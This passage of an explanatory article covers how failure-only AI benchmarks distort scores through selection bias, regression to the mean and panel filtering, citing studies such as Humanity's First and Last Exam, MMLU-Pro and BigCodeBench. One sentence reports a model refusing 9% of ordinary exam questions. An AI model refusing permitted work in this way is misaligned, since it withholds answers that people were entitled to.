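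If builders had sent each item to one of the nine models at random, they would have kept about 325 items and discarded 675. At least one of the other eight models would have been wrong on about 385 of the discarded items, or 57%. The figure would have been 96% if the models had made their errors independently, but they tended to miss the same items.

Keeping only the items that the one model asked got wrong also overstates how often all the models fail together. All nine models were wrong on 7% of the failure-exposing items (51 of 710) but would be wrong on 16% of the kept ones (51 of 325). The items are hard, and people disagree about many of them, so both the error rate and the loss are higher than they would be for everyday requests.

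Models disagree more often on other tests. In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), which compares models on logic puzzles, at least one model was right and another wrong in 91 of 127 matched cases. The sample is small and concentrated on puzzles of moderate difficulty for the models, where disagreement is most likely.

#### Failures that cling to one version of a prompt

Losing particular prompts would matter less if similar prompts exposed the same failures. Kelly and colleagues checked this using *Humanity's First Exam*, which groups its prompts into families of four close variants. In 122 of the 136 families, at least two of the 18 models failed at least one prompt. In 83 of those 122, a single prompt accounted for at least half of the family's failed answers.

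Some concentration would occur by chance, so Kelly and colleagues also calculated what to expect if each model's failures fell on a random prompt in the family. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt would then have accounted for 43% of the failed answers. It actually accounted for 61%. In an extreme case, the prompt that 15 of the 18 models failed had 78 failed answers, while the other three prompts in its family, which test the same spatial skill, had 11 in total. Builders who had discarded that prompt and kept the other three would have seen little sign of the problem.

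The exam also shows how much a single answer per prompt can miss. In the evaluation, each prompt was tried 108 times, and 385 of the 544 prompts drew at least one wrong answer, for a total of 5,552 wrong answers. One randomly chosen answer per prompt would be expected to catch about 51 of those 385 prompts and miss the other 334. Many of the missed prompts drew wrong answers only occasionally, and a second answer from the same model could also have revealed them, so the loss doesn't come only from differences between models.

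#### Choosing models that fail differently

Gorbett and colleagues found that using models from several companies improves a benchmark's coverage less than one might expect. They trained simple classifiers to read a model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity, then compared the errors for pairs of models. With one type of classifier, the errors had a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families.

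Tieman and Markou looked for a better predictor of shared failures than which company made the models. They used a file compressor to measure how much the writing of 38 models differed, based on the patterns that each pair's texts had in common. Pairs whose writing differed more tended to share fewer failures on ten unrelated benchmarks, although the association was modest.

If builders ask only one model per prompt and failure rates stay the same, using a more varied set of models doesn't increase the number of prompts they keep. It makes the kept prompts more varied, but it also increases the number they lose. These are prompts that the model asked answered correctly but another model in the set would have failed.

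### One model or all of them?

The obvious reason to ask only one model per prompt is that reviews cost money. With a budget of 3,000 reviews, the builders in the running example could have all three models answer 1,000 prompts and find 240 distinct prompts that expose a failure, or they could send each of 3,000 prompts of the same kind to only one model and find about 360.

Which option is cheaper depends on what a prompt costs compared with a review. Let a be the cost of a new prompt and b the cost of getting and reviewing one answer. The cost per failure-exposing prompt is then

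- (a + b) / 0.12 with one model per prompt, and
- (a + 3b) / 0.24 with all three.

The two are equal when a = b. If the prompts come free from conversation logs and a doctor has to review each answer, asking one model per prompt is the better choice. If an expert spends an hour writing each prompt and a program grades the answers, it makes sense to ask every model.

The break-even prompt cost depends on how much the models' failures overlap. Asking one model is cheaper than asking all K as long as a prompt costs less than (Kp̄ − d) / (d − p̄) reviews. This limit is about 0.3 reviews for ten models that fail independently on 5% of prompts. It is nearly 6 for Kohli's nine models, because they mostly fail on the same prompts. On this evidence, builders who only want a large number of failing prompts have good reason to ask one model.

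But the larger collection is not simply a bigger version of the smaller one:

| With 3,000 reviews | All three models fail | Only one model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models answer 1,000 prompts | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| One model answers each of 3,000 prompts | 180 | 180 | 360 |

Every model fails on all 120 extra prompts, so the larger total doesn't help builders find weaknesses that set one model apart from the others. Builders also can't tell which half of the 360 a prompt belongs to until they put those prompts to the other two models, which takes another 720 reviews. If they ask all three models from the start, they can tell immediately, and they also get each model's failure rate on the pool.

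A compromise is to ask the models in random order and stop at the first failure. This finds all 240 prompts in the pool of 1,000 on which at least one model fails, with about 2,700 reviews instead of 3,000. The saving is small because the other 760 prompts still need three reviews each.

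## What happens when the rejected prompts are asked again

The stored answers in a failure-only benchmark are all failures, so people who want to use it for testing have to put the prompts to a model again. In the running example, the 120 prompts that the builders can expect to keep are the 60 on which all three models fail, plus a third of those on which only one fails (10 for A, 20 for B and 30 for C). If someone now puts all 120 to each model, the results look like this:

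| Model | Base failure rate | Failures on the 120 kept prompts | Re-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 60 + 10 = 70 | 58% |
| B | 12% | 60 + 20 = 80 | 67% |
| C | 15% | 60 + 30 = 90 | 75% |

The re-run rates are far above the base rates because the builders discarded 760 prompts that every model answers correctly. They are below 100% because each model is also tested on prompts that were kept because another model failed them. For example, only 30 of the 120 stored answers came from model A, and A answers 50 of the kept prompts correctly.

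### A formula for the re-run rate

Let p_j(x) be the chance that model j fails on prompt x. Let p̄(x) be the average of p_j(x) over all the models the builders choose from, which is also the chance that prompt x is selected. Let E denote the average over all prompts in the pool.

1. The builders can expect to keep a share E[p̄] of the pool.
2. The share of the pool that they keep and that model j then fails on in the re-run is E[p_j × p̄].
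3. Dividing the second share by the first gives the re-run rate, E[p_j × p̄] / E[p̄].

The covariance of two quantities measures whether they tend to be high together. Here it is Cov(p_j, p̄) = E[p_j × p̄] − E[p_j] × E[p̄]. Substituting it into step 3 gives

re-run rate of model j = E[p_j] + Cov(p_j, p̄) / E[p̄],

where E[p_j] is the model's base failure rate. For model A, the covariance is 0.07 − 0.09 × 0.12 = 0.0592, so the re-run rate is 0.09 + 0.0592 / 0.12, or 58%.

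The re-run rate equals the base rate only if the covariance is zero, as it would be for a model equally likely to fail on every prompt. The covariance is usually positive because some prompts are hard for most models and because model j's own failures are included in the average p̄.

The formula also works for a new model that took no part in the selection, with p̄ still the average over the original models. For such a model, the covariance can easily be negative. Suppose model D fails on 100 of the 760 prompts that A, B and C all answer correctly, and on no others. Its base failure rate is 10%, worse than A's, but its re-run rate is 0%.

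The formula can't convert a re-run rate back into a base rate, because the covariance also depends on the discarded prompts. In the pool of 10,000 described earlier, A's re-run rate would still be 58%, but its base rate would be 0.9%.

### Regression to the mean

So far each model has always answered a given prompt the same way. Now take a single model whose answers vary. In a pool of 1,000 prompts, it always fails on 50 and has a 10% chance of failing on each of the other 950. The builders ask every prompt once and keep the failures. Then they ask all 1,000 again:

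| | Prompts | Failures the first time | Expected failures the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 145 | 145 (100%) | 59.5 (41%) |
| Discarded | 855 | 0 (0%) | 85.5 (10%) |
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 145 (14.5%) | 145 (14.5%) |

The model is the same both times, but its failure rate on the kept prompts falls from 100% to 41%. It failed 95 of those 145 prompts by chance the first time, and it will answer about nine in ten of them correctly on another try. It seems to get worse on the discarded prompts because some of its correct answers there were also due to chance.

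Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. When people select cases for an extreme result that was partly luck, a second measurement will on average be less extreme. The students with the lowest marks on one test usually do somewhat better on the next, even if nobody teaches them anything in between.

With a single model, p_j and p̄ are the same, so the formula becomes the base rate plus the ratio of the failure chance's variance to the base rate, or 0.145 + 0.0385 / 0.145 = 0.41. The variance measures how much the failure chance differs between prompts. If every prompt had the same failure chance, the re-run rate would fall to the base rate.

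#### How it can pass for progress

In the example above, the model would answer 59% of the rejected prompts correctly if asked again. A developer who tests the model's next version on those prompts may therefore announce that it has fixed 59% of the old version's failures, even if the two versions are identical.

The developer can check by rerunning the old version alongside the new one. Suppose the new version's chance of failing on each of the 950 prompts is 5% instead of 10%. It will fail on about 38% of the kept prompts, against 41% for the old version. So of the apparent improvement of 62 percentage points, 59 are regression to the mean and only 3 come from the new version. Over the whole pool, the base failure rate has dropped by a third, from 14.5% to 9.75%. Most of this improvement doesn't show up on the kept prompts because both versions always fail on so many of them.

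Regression to the mean happens only once, when the model first answers the prompts again. If the developer asks the same 145 prompts a third time, the failure rate will again be about 41%. It rises only if someone filters the prompts again. For example, the model fails about 60 of the prompts both of the first two times, and if asked only those again, it would fail 86% of the time.

#### How large the effect is in practice

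Real models can be more consistent than this one. Kelly and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers 15.5% of the time on *Humanity's First Exam*. In four tries at the same prompt, it would be wrong every time on 10.6% of prompts and right every time on 79.2%. These figures imply that if someone kept the prompts GPT-5.5 got wrong on a single try and asked them again, it would be wrong on 78% to 84% of them. For GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, the range is 70% to 76%.

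A developer could therefore see 16% to 30% of a model's failures disappear on this exam without changing the model. The share will differ on other kinds of prompts and also depends on settings that affect how much a model's answers vary.

### Leaving out the source model

An obvious fix is to exclude, for each prompt, the model whose failure put that prompt into the benchmark. If a prompt was included because model A failed on it, only the answers from models B and C count.

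Geneticists have long used this idea, which they call the *proband method*. The German physician Wilhelm Weinberg proposed it in 1912, and the statistician Ronald Fisher examined it in 1934. They were interested in diseases that each child of two carrier parents has a one in four chance of inheriting. Doctors find such families through a sick child, the *proband*, so they miss carrier parents whose children are all healthy.

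Among 16 carrier families with two children each, on average nine have no sick child, six have one and one has two. Doctors can find only the seven families with a sick child, in which 8 of the 14 children are sick, or 57%. In the proband method, they take each of the 8 sick children in turn and count only that child's sibling. Six of these siblings are healthy and two are sick, which gives the correct rate of 25%.

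The method works because, in a carrier family, one child being sick doesn't make a sibling more likely to be sick. For models, the equivalent condition is that every prompt is equally hard and the models fail independently of each other. If A, B and C failed independently at their base rates of 9%, 12% and 15%, A's ordinary re-run rate would be about 32%. Leaving out the prompts added because A failed them would lower it to the correct 9%.

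In the running example, the models' failures overlap, and the repair doesn't work:

| Source model | Kept prompts | Answers from the other two models | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| **Total** | **120** | **240** | **120 (50%)** |

The result is 50%, but the true average failure rate is 12%. Leaving out the source model removes the part of the covariance due to a model's own failures, but not the part due to prompts being hard for several models. The 50% is still meaningful as the chance that another model fails on a prompt that one model has already failed.

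With real models the error can be even larger. In the FinGREAT test described earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 7% of the passages wrong. A test using only the passages that one model got wrong would give the other a failure rate of 77%.

The comparison with genetics also fails in another way. The 25% applies only to carrier families, which were the only families the geneticists wanted a rate for, so they didn't need to count families without the gene. But a base failure rate includes the prompts on which no model ever fails, and leaving out the source model doesn't show how many of those there are.

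### Loose and strict filters

Builders who collect several answers before deciding have to choose how many must be wrong. Take the single model again, the one that always fails on 50 prompts and has a 10% chance of failing on each of the other 950. The choice of rule can put its re-run rate almost anywhere between its base rate and 100%:

| The builders keep a prompt if | Prompts kept | Re-run rate |
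|---|---|---|
| at least 1 of 20 answers is wrong | about 885 | 15% |
| the only answer is wrong | 145 | 41% |
| all 4 of 4 answers are wrong | about 50 | 99.8% |

The loose rule in the top row removes few prompts, so the re-run rate is close to the base rate of 14.5%. The strict rule in the bottom row leaves almost only prompts on which the model always fails. Two well-known benchmarks used similar rules, but each applied its rule to several models.

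### Scores on Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* used a loose filter, in which one wrong answer in 20 was enough to keep a seed prompt. The top five models, all newer than the prompts, answer correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Of the 18 models in the main ranking, GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest at 97.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scores lowest at 68.7%.

Kelly and colleagues put more weight on a stricter score, the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when asked each of the four prompts in a family four times. The top five models score between 80.5% and 92.4%. Even occasional mistakes lower this score substantially, since a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each answer would get 85%.

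It's tempting to read the 96% to 98% as a sign that the newest models have overcome the weaknesses that the exam was built to expose. But two very different histories would lead to a score of about 97%:

- **Chance.** Every model, old or new, has a 3% chance of getting any of the prompts wrong. A prompt like that has a 46% chance of producing at least one mistake in 20 answers, so many would pass the filter. The new models then get 97%, which is no better than the old ones.
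- **Progress.** The old models often fail on these prompts, and the new ones have learned to answer them.

The team also tested five of the models it had used for filtering. GPT-5.5 was right 84.5% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 71.3%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 64.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 60.0%. Chance therefore can't be the whole explanation. Six other previous-generation models, which weren't used for filtering, were right between 67% and 87% of the time, so the newest models do seem to be better at these prompts.

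It is still unclear how much of the high score comes from progress and how much from chance. Separating them requires knowing how often the filtering models were wrong on each prompt when the team selected it. Kelly and colleagues don't report this, or how much reasoning effort the models used at that stage. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scores 64.7% at high effort but 39.0% at low effort, so if the team filtered at low effort, some of the mistakes would have disappeared just from raising the effort.

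Selection also affects the gap of 13 percentage points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, because the team chose the prompts partly based on GPT-5.5's mistakes but not GPT-6.2 Astra's. The gap would probably be smaller across all the candidate prompts the team wrote, including those the filtering models always answered correctly.

Testing only newer models has the same effect as leaving out the source model, and the same weakness. If the newer models share any weak spots with the older ones, their error rates of 2% to 4% are higher than they would be on all the candidates.

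### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter filter for *Humanity's Last Exam*, an academic test intended to be too hard for the best models of the time to pass. They collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts in subjects from mathematics to classical ballet. Before submitting a question, each expert had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, since that could be a lucky guess.

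The scores at launch in early 2025 were very low:

| Model | Used in the filter? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (questions without images) | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (questions without images) | no | 13.4% |

According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), the filter explains why these scores were so much lower than those on popular tests, where chatbots scored more than 90%. Phan and colleagues themselves call the low scores "partially by design".

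A model can score above zero on questions it previously got wrong because its answers vary and it sometimes guesses correctly. This effect, called regression to the mean, is small here. The four filter models in the table had been wrong on every exact-answer question, and in the new test they got between 2.7% and 8.0% of all the questions right. Some of that may come from the multiple-choice questions on which the filter allowed one model to be right, or from changes that reviewers asked for after the filter.

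Phan and colleagues could have removed these questions by filtering again, but they chose to keep them. They warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress." A rise in accuracy from 3% to 5% may therefore be only weak evidence of improvement.

Grok 2's results also show that leaving out the source model isn't enough to remove the selection bias. Grok 2 wasn't used to filter the questions, yet it was wrong 97% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. If half a dozen leading models all get a question wrong, another model of the same generation usually will too.

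Scores have since risen a lot. Phan and colleagues thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. By October 2026, the top two scores in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, which lists independently run tests, were 61.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59.1% for Claude Fable 5.1.

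Regression to the mean explains only a small part of this rise. The filter models were tested again at launch, and their scores show that chance added a few percentage points. The rest is a real improvement on these questions, unless models have seen the answers in training. Most of the questions are public, and Phan and colleagues keep a private set to check for this. Some answer keys are also wrong, which makes very high scores hard to interpret.

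However, the filter made the models' later improvement look larger by pushing their starting scores close to zero. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 led to a question that went on to human review. In most of the other 57,000, presumably, at least one model gave the right answer. Even if only one of the six models was right each time, their average accuracy over all the attempts would have been about 14%. After filtering, the four models whose launch scores appear in the table averaged about 5%. The true average before filtering could have been much higher than 14%, but the published counts don't include how many models answered each question correctly.

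## How the selection changes comparisons between models

People who test models on rejected prompts usually want to rank the models, and they rank them by re-run rate. In the running example this ranking is correct, with A best and C worst. The ranking can also be reversed, depending on which models supplied the failures and how much those failures overlap.

### When all the failures come from one model

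Suppose again that the builders send all 1,000 prompts to A alone and keep the 90 on which it fails. This time they test all three models on those 90:

| Model | Base failure rate | Failures on the 90 kept prompts | Re-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 90 | 100% |
| B | 12% | 60 | 67% |
| C | 15% | 60 | 67% |

Model A is the best of the three, but on the benchmark it looks like the worst by a wide margin. The benchmark also shows no difference between B and C, because the builders discarded every prompt that A answers correctly, and those include all the prompts on which only one of B and C fails.

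If a developer collects failures from its own model and then tests competitors' models on them, the competitors will probably look better, even if they fail more often in general.

### When each prompt goes to a random model

Random assignment spreads the handicap over all the models, but it doesn't guarantee the right order. Suppose that in another pool of 1,000 prompts, A alone fails on 120, B and C both fail on a different 90, and no model fails on the rest. The builders have a one in three chance of catching each of A's failures and a two in three chance of catching each failure B and C share. They can expect to keep 40 of the 120 and 60 of the 90, so A would fail on fewer of the kept prompts than B or C, even though it fails on more of the full pool.

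| Model | Base failure rate | Failures on the 100 kept prompts | Re-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 40 | 40% |
| B | 9% | 60 | 60% |
| C | 9% | 60 | 60% |

Model A fails most often but gets the best score. Including both B and C worsens both their scores, because the builders catch the failures they share more often. Two versions of the same company's model could easily share failures like this.

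The number of stored answers from each model gives the right order here. On average, A supplies 40 and B and C supply 30 each, which matches the ratio of their base failure rates because assignment is equal across the models. Anyone who still has the source models' names can therefore check a ranking by re-run rate against these counts.

With only two models and fixed answers, the re-run failure rates put the models in the right order on average. Prompts that both models fail add equally to both totals, and each prompt that only one fails has the same 50% chance of being kept. But if answers vary, the order can be wrong even with two models. Suppose A always fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts and never on the others, so its base failure rate is 5%, while B has a 10% chance of failing on each prompt. After random assignment, A's re-run rate is about 37% and B's is still 10%, because A fails on the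 same prompts again and B mostly doesn't.

### Why a model's own vote can't raise its score

In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) studied whether being on the panel that filtered the prompts puts a model at a disadvantage. Li describes each panel model as "voting" on a question by getting it right or wrong.

Take a panel of four models, A, B, C and D, and a rule that keeps a question only if fewer than half of them answer it correctly, which means at most one. The effect of A's vote depends on the other three:

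| Correct answers among B, C and D | If A is wrong | If A is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | keep | keep |
| 1 | keep | drop |
| 2 or 3 | drop | drop |

A's vote matters only in the middle row, where the builders keep the questions A gets wrong and drop the ones it gets right.

Now compare this panel with one in which an outside model, X, has A's seat. The two panels keep different questions only where exactly one of B, C and D is right and A and X disagree. Putting A back in its seat adds questions that A gets wrong and removes questions that A gets right. Neither change can raise A's score. If A scores s on the questions kept with X on the panel, and putting A back adds a questions and removes r, leaving n, then A's score falls by

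(a × s + r × (1 − s)) / n,

which is never negative. For example, if X's panel keeps 100 questions and A answers 40 of them correctly, adding 10 and removing 10 leaves A with 30 correct answers out of 100, a loss of 10 percentage points. Li proves this for any panel, any threshold and any set of questions.

The proof compares A's score on two sets of questions. It doesn't show that A will rank below any particular model, since the selection also counts against the other panel members. It also requires that the answers being scored are the same ones used to select the questions. With fresh answers, a model can do better on questions selected by its own failures than on those selected by another model's. Suppose A has a 50% chance of failing on each of 10 questions and a 10% chance on each of 90 others, while X always fails on the 10 and never on the 90. A benchmark built only from X's failures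 contains the 10 questions, and A fails on about half of them in a re-run. A benchmark built only from A's failures contains about 14 questions, but about 9 of those come from the 90 that A usually gets right, so A's failure rate in a re-run is about 24%.

### How large the penalty is

Li measured the penalty for panel members using archived results for two tests. BigCodeBench has 1,140 programming tasks, and its harder version keeps only tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve, among other criteria. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions on school and professional subjects. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, leaves out questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li applied these rules with 100 random panels of each size. The penalty is how much higher a member's score is when an outsider replaces it on the panel than when the outsider replaces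 another member.

On BigCodeBench, the penalty fell from 4.07 percentage points in panels of eight models to 0.39 in panels of 96, roughly halving each time the panel doubled. On MMLU it fell more slowly, from 6.48 points with eight models to 1.03 with 64. The penalties in the eight-model panels are larger than many of the gaps between neighboring models on a leaderboard.

A larger panel didn't remove the part of the penalty that comes from related models. When Li replaced a member together with its relatives on the panel, the relatives added between 0.25 and 1.26 points to the penalty on MMLU, and this amount didn't decline steadily as panels grew. On BigCodeBench they added at most 0.25 points.

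Li's most useful result for a benchmark that people re-run is that part of the penalty carries over to answers that weren't used in the vote. BigCodeBench has two versions of each task, one with detailed documentation and one with a shorter instruction. Li had panels of eight vote with their answers to the detailed version, then scored the members on the short one. They lost 1.24 points, compared with 4.05 on the answers used in the vote. Across panel sizes, and whichever version they voted with, about a third of the penalty carried over. Repeating exactly the same prompt would probably preserve more of it than changing the wording does, though Li didn't test that.

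A model can also score lower because other models from its family voted on which questions to keep. Li compared panels of eight that had four members from one model family with panels that had only one. On the questions kept by the panels with four, models from that family that had never voted scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models from unaffected families. Li detected an effect of up to one point in six of seven families.

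Kelly and colleagues selected the variants in *Humanity's First Exam* using a lopsided panel of three Google models, three Anthropic models and one OpenAI model. If new models share weak spots with their predecessors, this could slightly favor OpenAI's models. It is hard to guess the size of any advantage from Li's results, because the exam's selection rule is much looser.

### When the ranking changes

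A penalty of a few points changes the order only if models are close together. Li checked how often pairs of models changed places on benchmarks that builders had actually filtered, and compared this with random sets of questions of the same size, where some close pairs change places by chance:

| Models compared | Pairs | Pairs that changed order | Expected range for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
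| BigCodeBench-Hard, all models | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 |
| MMLU-Pro, 5 panel members and 70 unrelated models | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
| The same, but only models scoring at least 30% on the kept questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |
| MMLU-Pro, descendants of Llama-2-7b against unrelated models | 770 | 315 | 1–9 |

On BigCodeBench-Hard, the filter changed the models' ranking no more than chance would. The same was true of MMLU-Pro for models that did clearly better than guessing, although Li chose the 30% cutoff after seeing the results.

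Most of the extra changes in model order on MMLU-Pro were among weak models. The filter left questions so hard for them that 31 unrelated models scored between 24% and 27%. Guessing gives 25%, so the order of these models on those questions is mostly noise.

The last row looks more like an effect of the panel. Meta's Llama-2 family supplied four of the eight panel models, and other developers built many models on top of it. Li found 36 pairs in which the order reversed by more than sampling error could explain. In all 36, the model that lost its lead was descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. Difficulty alone explains some of the changes. When Li compared the 770 pairs on sets of questions matched for subject, difficulty and answer key, the expected number of changes rose to between 34 and 44, still far below 315.

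The panel members lost an average of 1.68 points more on the kept questions than other models of similar ability, but the gap varied widely. It was 5.36 points for Llama-2-13b, while Yi-6B did about a point better than comparable models. A similar estimate on MMLU-Pro's own questions, which have up to ten options, was 1.57 points, but about one in seven groups of models that hadn't voted showed a gap at least that large.

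Li can't attribute these MMLU-Pro results to the panel with certainty, because the builders removed more questions in a later review and the published files don't show which step removed each question. The original votes are also missing, so Li used other runs for the five panel members with archived results. The measurements by panel size are limited too, because they come from one archived run per model and prompt format and use random panels, whereas real builders choose theirs.

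Li recommends that benchmark builders who filter questions with a panel of models publish the names and families of the panel members, the exact filtering rule (including how it handles ties), and each member's result on every question. Anyone comparing models on the benchmark should report panel members and other models from the same families separately, and say whether the scored answers are the same ones used in the panel's vote. A failure-only benchmark can follow the same advice by naming the source model of each prompt.

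### A legal exam filtered with one model

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used a single model to select questions from an exam taken by candidates for Ukraine's appellate courts. The exam has 11,990 multiple-choice questions, some with wrong options so implausible that a model can pick the right one without seeing the question. To remove these, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, in eight random orders, and discarded the questions on which it picked the right option at least five times. That left 8,128 questions.

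Ovcharov then tested 13 models, including Haiku, with the questions still hidden. The last column below averages each model's scores on kept and discarded questions, weighted by the number of questions in each group. It is approximate because the scores on discarded questions come from a sample of 200.

| Model | Kept questions | Discarded questions | Whole exam (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 78.9% | 60% |
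| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 73.0% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 80.0% | 40% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.4% | 66.5% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 33.7% | 31% |

Haiku ranks about third of the 13 models at guessing on the whole exam but last on the kept questions, where it scores below the 25% expected from chance. Llama 3.1 8B rises from last to third without using the content of the options. It answers "A" 92% of the time, and "A" is the correct answer to 29% of the questions.

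GPT-5.6 still gets half of the kept questions right without seeing them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Ovcharov tested later, gets 49%. Testing only Haiku would have wrongly suggested that the filter had worked. The filtering lowered scores more for models that tended to choose the same options as Haiku. This correlation was 0.89 across 12 models, but 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B.

The filter had little effect on the order of ordinary exam scores. With the questions visible, Haiku got 57.5% of a sample of the kept questions right, almost the same as Amazon's Nova Pro at 58.0%. On the discarded questions, Haiku scored 80.5% and Nova Pro 73.9%. Ovcharov selected questions using blind guesses, so a model's normal exam answers are separate outputs from the guesses used to select the questions, as in Li's test with two wordings.

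The study covers one exam and one filter model. Ovcharov advises using several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will survive.

### A filter that could favor its own panel

The direction of the bias depends on which answers count as failures. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Japanese test of whether models refuse unethical medical requests. It started with 3,350 harmful questions and kept the 1,935 that at least two of five models refused. Refusing is the correct behavior here, so the filter kept questions that those five models tended to handle well. A failure-only benchmark would instead have kept questions that they tended not to refuse.

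Liu and colleagues checked whether taking part in the filtering had inflated the panel models' scores. Only one panel model, Claude Sonnet 4, was also in the final evaluation. It scored 9.06 out of 10 for safety, below the 9.36 of Claude Opus 4.1, which wasn't on the panel. They also compared the panel's five model families with three models from other families, which averaged 6.17. Claude and GPT models averaged well above that (8.81 and 8.75), Qwen models averaged about the same (6.27), and Gemini and DeepSeek models averaged less (5.66 and 5.62).

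This is weak evidence against a bias. Opus may be safer than Sonnet, in which case it could stay ahead even if the filter had helped Sonnet. The overall difference between panel families and the others wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.30), but with only three models for comparison, the test could miss a large effect. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out a remaining effect. A more direct check would turn a sample of the 1,415 discarded questions into conversations too, and see whether the panel families lose their advantage on those.

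### When people write prompts to make one model fail

The studies so far use automatic filters, and most use panels. The closest evidence on human rejection of a single model's answers comes from an older study, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021).

Most of that study is also about automatic filtering. Phang and colleagues used four language tests and 18 models, filtering each test against one model at a time. Their method trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the text and removed the examples that the classifiers usually got right. Filtering with a stronger model produced a harder test. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where chance is about 33%.

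The models' ranking depended on which model did the filtering. When Phang and colleagues filtered a test with the same pretrained model they were evaluating, that model almost always fell several places and never rose. They note that some instability is expected when all the scores are close to chance. Li later found that most of the changes on MMLU-Pro also occurred among scores close to chance.

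Phang and colleagues then examined two datasets that people had written to make a particular model fail. For one of them, ANLI, the writers composed pairs of sentences and saw immediately whether the model misjudged how the sentences were related. The second and third rounds targeted the model RoBERTa-large. On those rounds, most models scored at about chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-large scored markedly below chance. Phang and colleagues had trained their own copy of RoBERTa-large on somewhat different data, so the disadvantage extended to a model closely related to the one the writers had targeted. They drew no firm conclusion from this because only two of their models had been targets in the human-written datasets.

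The direction of the effect therefore probably also applies to human review of one model's answers, but Li's penalties in percentage points don't. When one model's failures alone determine the selection, its handicap should be larger than in a panel of eight. Re-running the model to get fresh answers reduces the handicap, but the reduction is smaller if the model fails consistently. GPT-5.5, for instance, would repeat roughly four in five of its failures on *Humanity's First Exam*, so most of its handicap would remain. None of these studies measured the effect for long, open-ended answers that a person accepts or rejects.

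OpenAI acknowledged this kind of bias in its science benchmark, *FrontierScience* (2026). Experts wrote the problems, and OpenAI discarded some that its internal models solved, so it expects the test to be "somewhat biased against these models relative to others". GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad-style problems, with 77%. According to The Decoder, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71%. If GPT-5.2 shares weaknesses with the internal models, its lead over Gemini would probably be larger on an unfiltered set. But the olympiad set has only 100 questions, so a one-point lead could be due to chance.

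## Why reviewers' mistakes gather among the rejected answers

In the examples so far, the reviewer never made a mistake. Real reviewers, whether people or models, reject some good answers and accept some bad ones.

Suppose a reviewer judges 2,000 answers, of which 100 are failures. The reviewer catches 80 of the failures and wrongly rejects 3% of the 1,900 good answers:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
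|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good answers | 57 | 1,843 | 1,900 |
| **Total** | **137** | **1,863** | **2,000** |

The reviewer judged 1,923 of the 2,000 answers (96%) correctly. But 57 of the 137 rejected answers (42%) are good, and the builders of a failure-only benchmark keep only those 137.

This reviewer isn't especially harsh, but there are 19 good answers for every failure, so wrongly rejecting even a small share of the good ones adds many entries to the file. Mistakes are much rarer among the accepted answers, where only 20 of 1,863, or about 1%, are failures.

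### More false rejections as models improve

If the models get better and the reviewer stays the same, a growing share of the rejections will be false:

| Failures in 2,000 answers | Failures caught | Good answers rejected | Share of rejections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (20%) | 320 | 48 | 13% |
| 100 (5%) | 80 | 57 | 42% |
| 20 (1%) | 16 | about 59 | 79% |
| 2 (0.1%) | about 2 | about 60 | 97% |

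Let p be the failure rate, s the share of failures that the reviewer catches, and f the share of good answers that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

false share of rejections = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + s × p).

If a model never failed, this reviewer would still mistakenly reject about 60 of its 2,000 answers. Sixty rejected answers therefore don't show that a model's failure rate is above zero, although a single one would if the reviewer were perfect.

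False rejections also make models look more alike. In the running example, model C fails 67% more often than model A. With equal random assignment, a perfect reviewer would reject 67% more answers from C than from A on average. This reviewer would reject only 47% more in the pool of 1,000 prompts, and about 13% more in the pool of 10,000, where real failures are rarer.

### The missed failures are among the discarded answers

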